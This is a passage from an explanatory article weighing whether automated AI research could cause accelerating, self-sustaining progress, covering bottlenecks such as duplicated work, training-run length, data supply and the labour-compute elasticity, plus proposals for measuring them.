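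Other omissions make the true r harder to estimate. The estimates mostly measure how much less computing it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing it takes to run a model, which may improve at a different rate. Most estimates also leave out gains made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools, which would make them too low. They count researchers by who publishes papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields and treats a mediocre researcher as equal to a brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate's data are shakier than most people realise and that experiments would help most.

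Progress exploded in 49% of the runs of Tadepalli's model, but the model uses chips only to run AI researchers. The 49% therefore does not account for a shortage of experiments, which would be a further obstacle.

### Duplicated work and long training runs

A million AI researchers are much less useful if they all have the same idea. Two factories that each make a thousand loaves produce two thousand loaves, but two research teams that discover the same recipe produce only one recipe. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, uses this difference to question the usual models, in which each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion forever. He argues that there is a limit to how many researchers a field can use at any given time.

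Part of the limit is coordination, because researchers have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI researchers should be better at some of this than people, because a new copy can start with all the information the others have. But copies of one model share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

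The remaining limit is time, because some calculations in an AI experiment have to wait for earlier ones. A company with more chips can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish any one of them sooner.

Companies can raise these limits by improving how they organise parallel work, for instance with software that coordinates teams of agents. In Trammell's model, the usual forecast of an explosion still holds if these methods improve as fast as the supply of researchers grows. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the technology under study, the explosion happens later. If they improve only enough to maintain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured how fast these methods improve in AI research.

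Training runs are the most obvious delay, since they can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' projection, software doublings take less than three months by the third and about two weeks by the ninth. If the AI researchers had to wait for a new model to finish training, they could hardly benefit from one doubling before the next was due. Companies might avoid the wait if they keep improving an existing model or make it cheaper to run, and more efficient training could shorten the runs themselves. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far these methods can go.

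Data could also run short, since the supply of text on the internet may not support even the current rate of progress after 2028. For coding and mathematics, companies already train models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Much AI research suits this approach because an agent can test whether a change helped. It works less well in fields such as biology, where getting the answer requires a slow experiment.

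Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is possible, but based on limited data, they think it would not be if experiments have to grow with frontier models. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, but small experiments may miss what works only at large scale. The transformer design, for example, brings large gains at high levels of compute but fairly small ones at low levels. Davidson co-wrote the paper, so its assessment is not fully independent of his.

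### Measuring the whole feedback loop

Researchers can avoid the disagreement about σ by measuring what it affects. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a more capable model improves the next one, whatever the bottlenecks. They express this feedback as the product of three quantities. If the product is above 1, AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

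1. The return to research is how fast software efficiency grows compared with research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so they set this at about 1.
2. The capability return is how much research effort rises when models become more capable. They found almost no direct evidence on it.
3. The last quantity is how much models improve when software becomes more efficient. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

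For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must therefore roughly double research effort, so that software efficiency can double again just as quickly. That is about 15% more research effort per point. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

To see whether AI was close to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave researchers little help at that time and has since made them four times as productive, the figure Anthropic's staff estimated in the survey. This works out to a productivity gain of about 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

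The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the survey overstated the gain, and quadrupling staff productivity does not quadruple research output when hardware stays the same. If research effort had only doubled, the figure would be about 4%. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, while the calculation uses a different model's score. But the figure for the latest models could be much higher than an average over more than a year.

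The 15% threshold is uncertain too. It is based on the assumption that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold growth. At that rate, if research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. In a METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

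A loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Agents might quickly improve everything that is easy to measure and then have to wait for progress on something they are bad at. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts and think AI could advance rapidly at coding, mathematics and improving algorithms but much more slowly at messier work.

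*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* describes a similar threshold using a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger effect in the next round of development. Development can cross this threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be fast below it.

The supply of hardware is also not fixed. The stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to accelerate progress mainly in this way, through wide use across the economy, including in chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration, partly because it is slower. It also faces obstacles that software does not, such as local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American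 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### What past automation adds

In most of the historical cases, machines became abundant while people's time stayed scarce. A software-only singularity would reverse this, making thought abundant while machines stayed scarce. Evidence from one direction would apply to the other if σ were the same in both, but there is little reason to expect that. Whitfill and Wu's data have the same limitation, because computing became cheaper relative to researchers throughout the period they cover.

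In a few cases, reasoning has replaced some experiments. The A-Lab's software could skip some recipes, and genetic evidence helps drug companies choose targets, but neither removed the need for experiments. Chip designers saved the most, because they could simulate a circuit instead of paying a factory to make it. AI researchers cannot make the same switch, because their experiments already run on computers, so they can only make the runs smaller or do fewer of them.

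Mathematics shows what can happen when research needs almost no experiments. AI research probably depends on experiments more than mathematics does and less than drug development does, but the historical record doesn't show how much. The record supports Erdil and Barnett's general warning that scarce inputs limit progress once others become abundant, but it doesn't support the σ of 0.7 that they borrow.

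Better evidence would have to come from AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how their research spending breaks down. Chan and colleagues also want the spending breakdown. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

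To measure σ, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and experimental compute different teams receive. They could vary AI labour instead of human labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. But doubling is too small a change for managers to judge the difference. If labour and compute have equal shares, twice the labour on the same hardware should speed up progress 1.38 times at σ = 0.7 and 1.47 times at σ = 2.58. With ten times the labour, the predicted speed-ups are 2.4 and 4.6 times.
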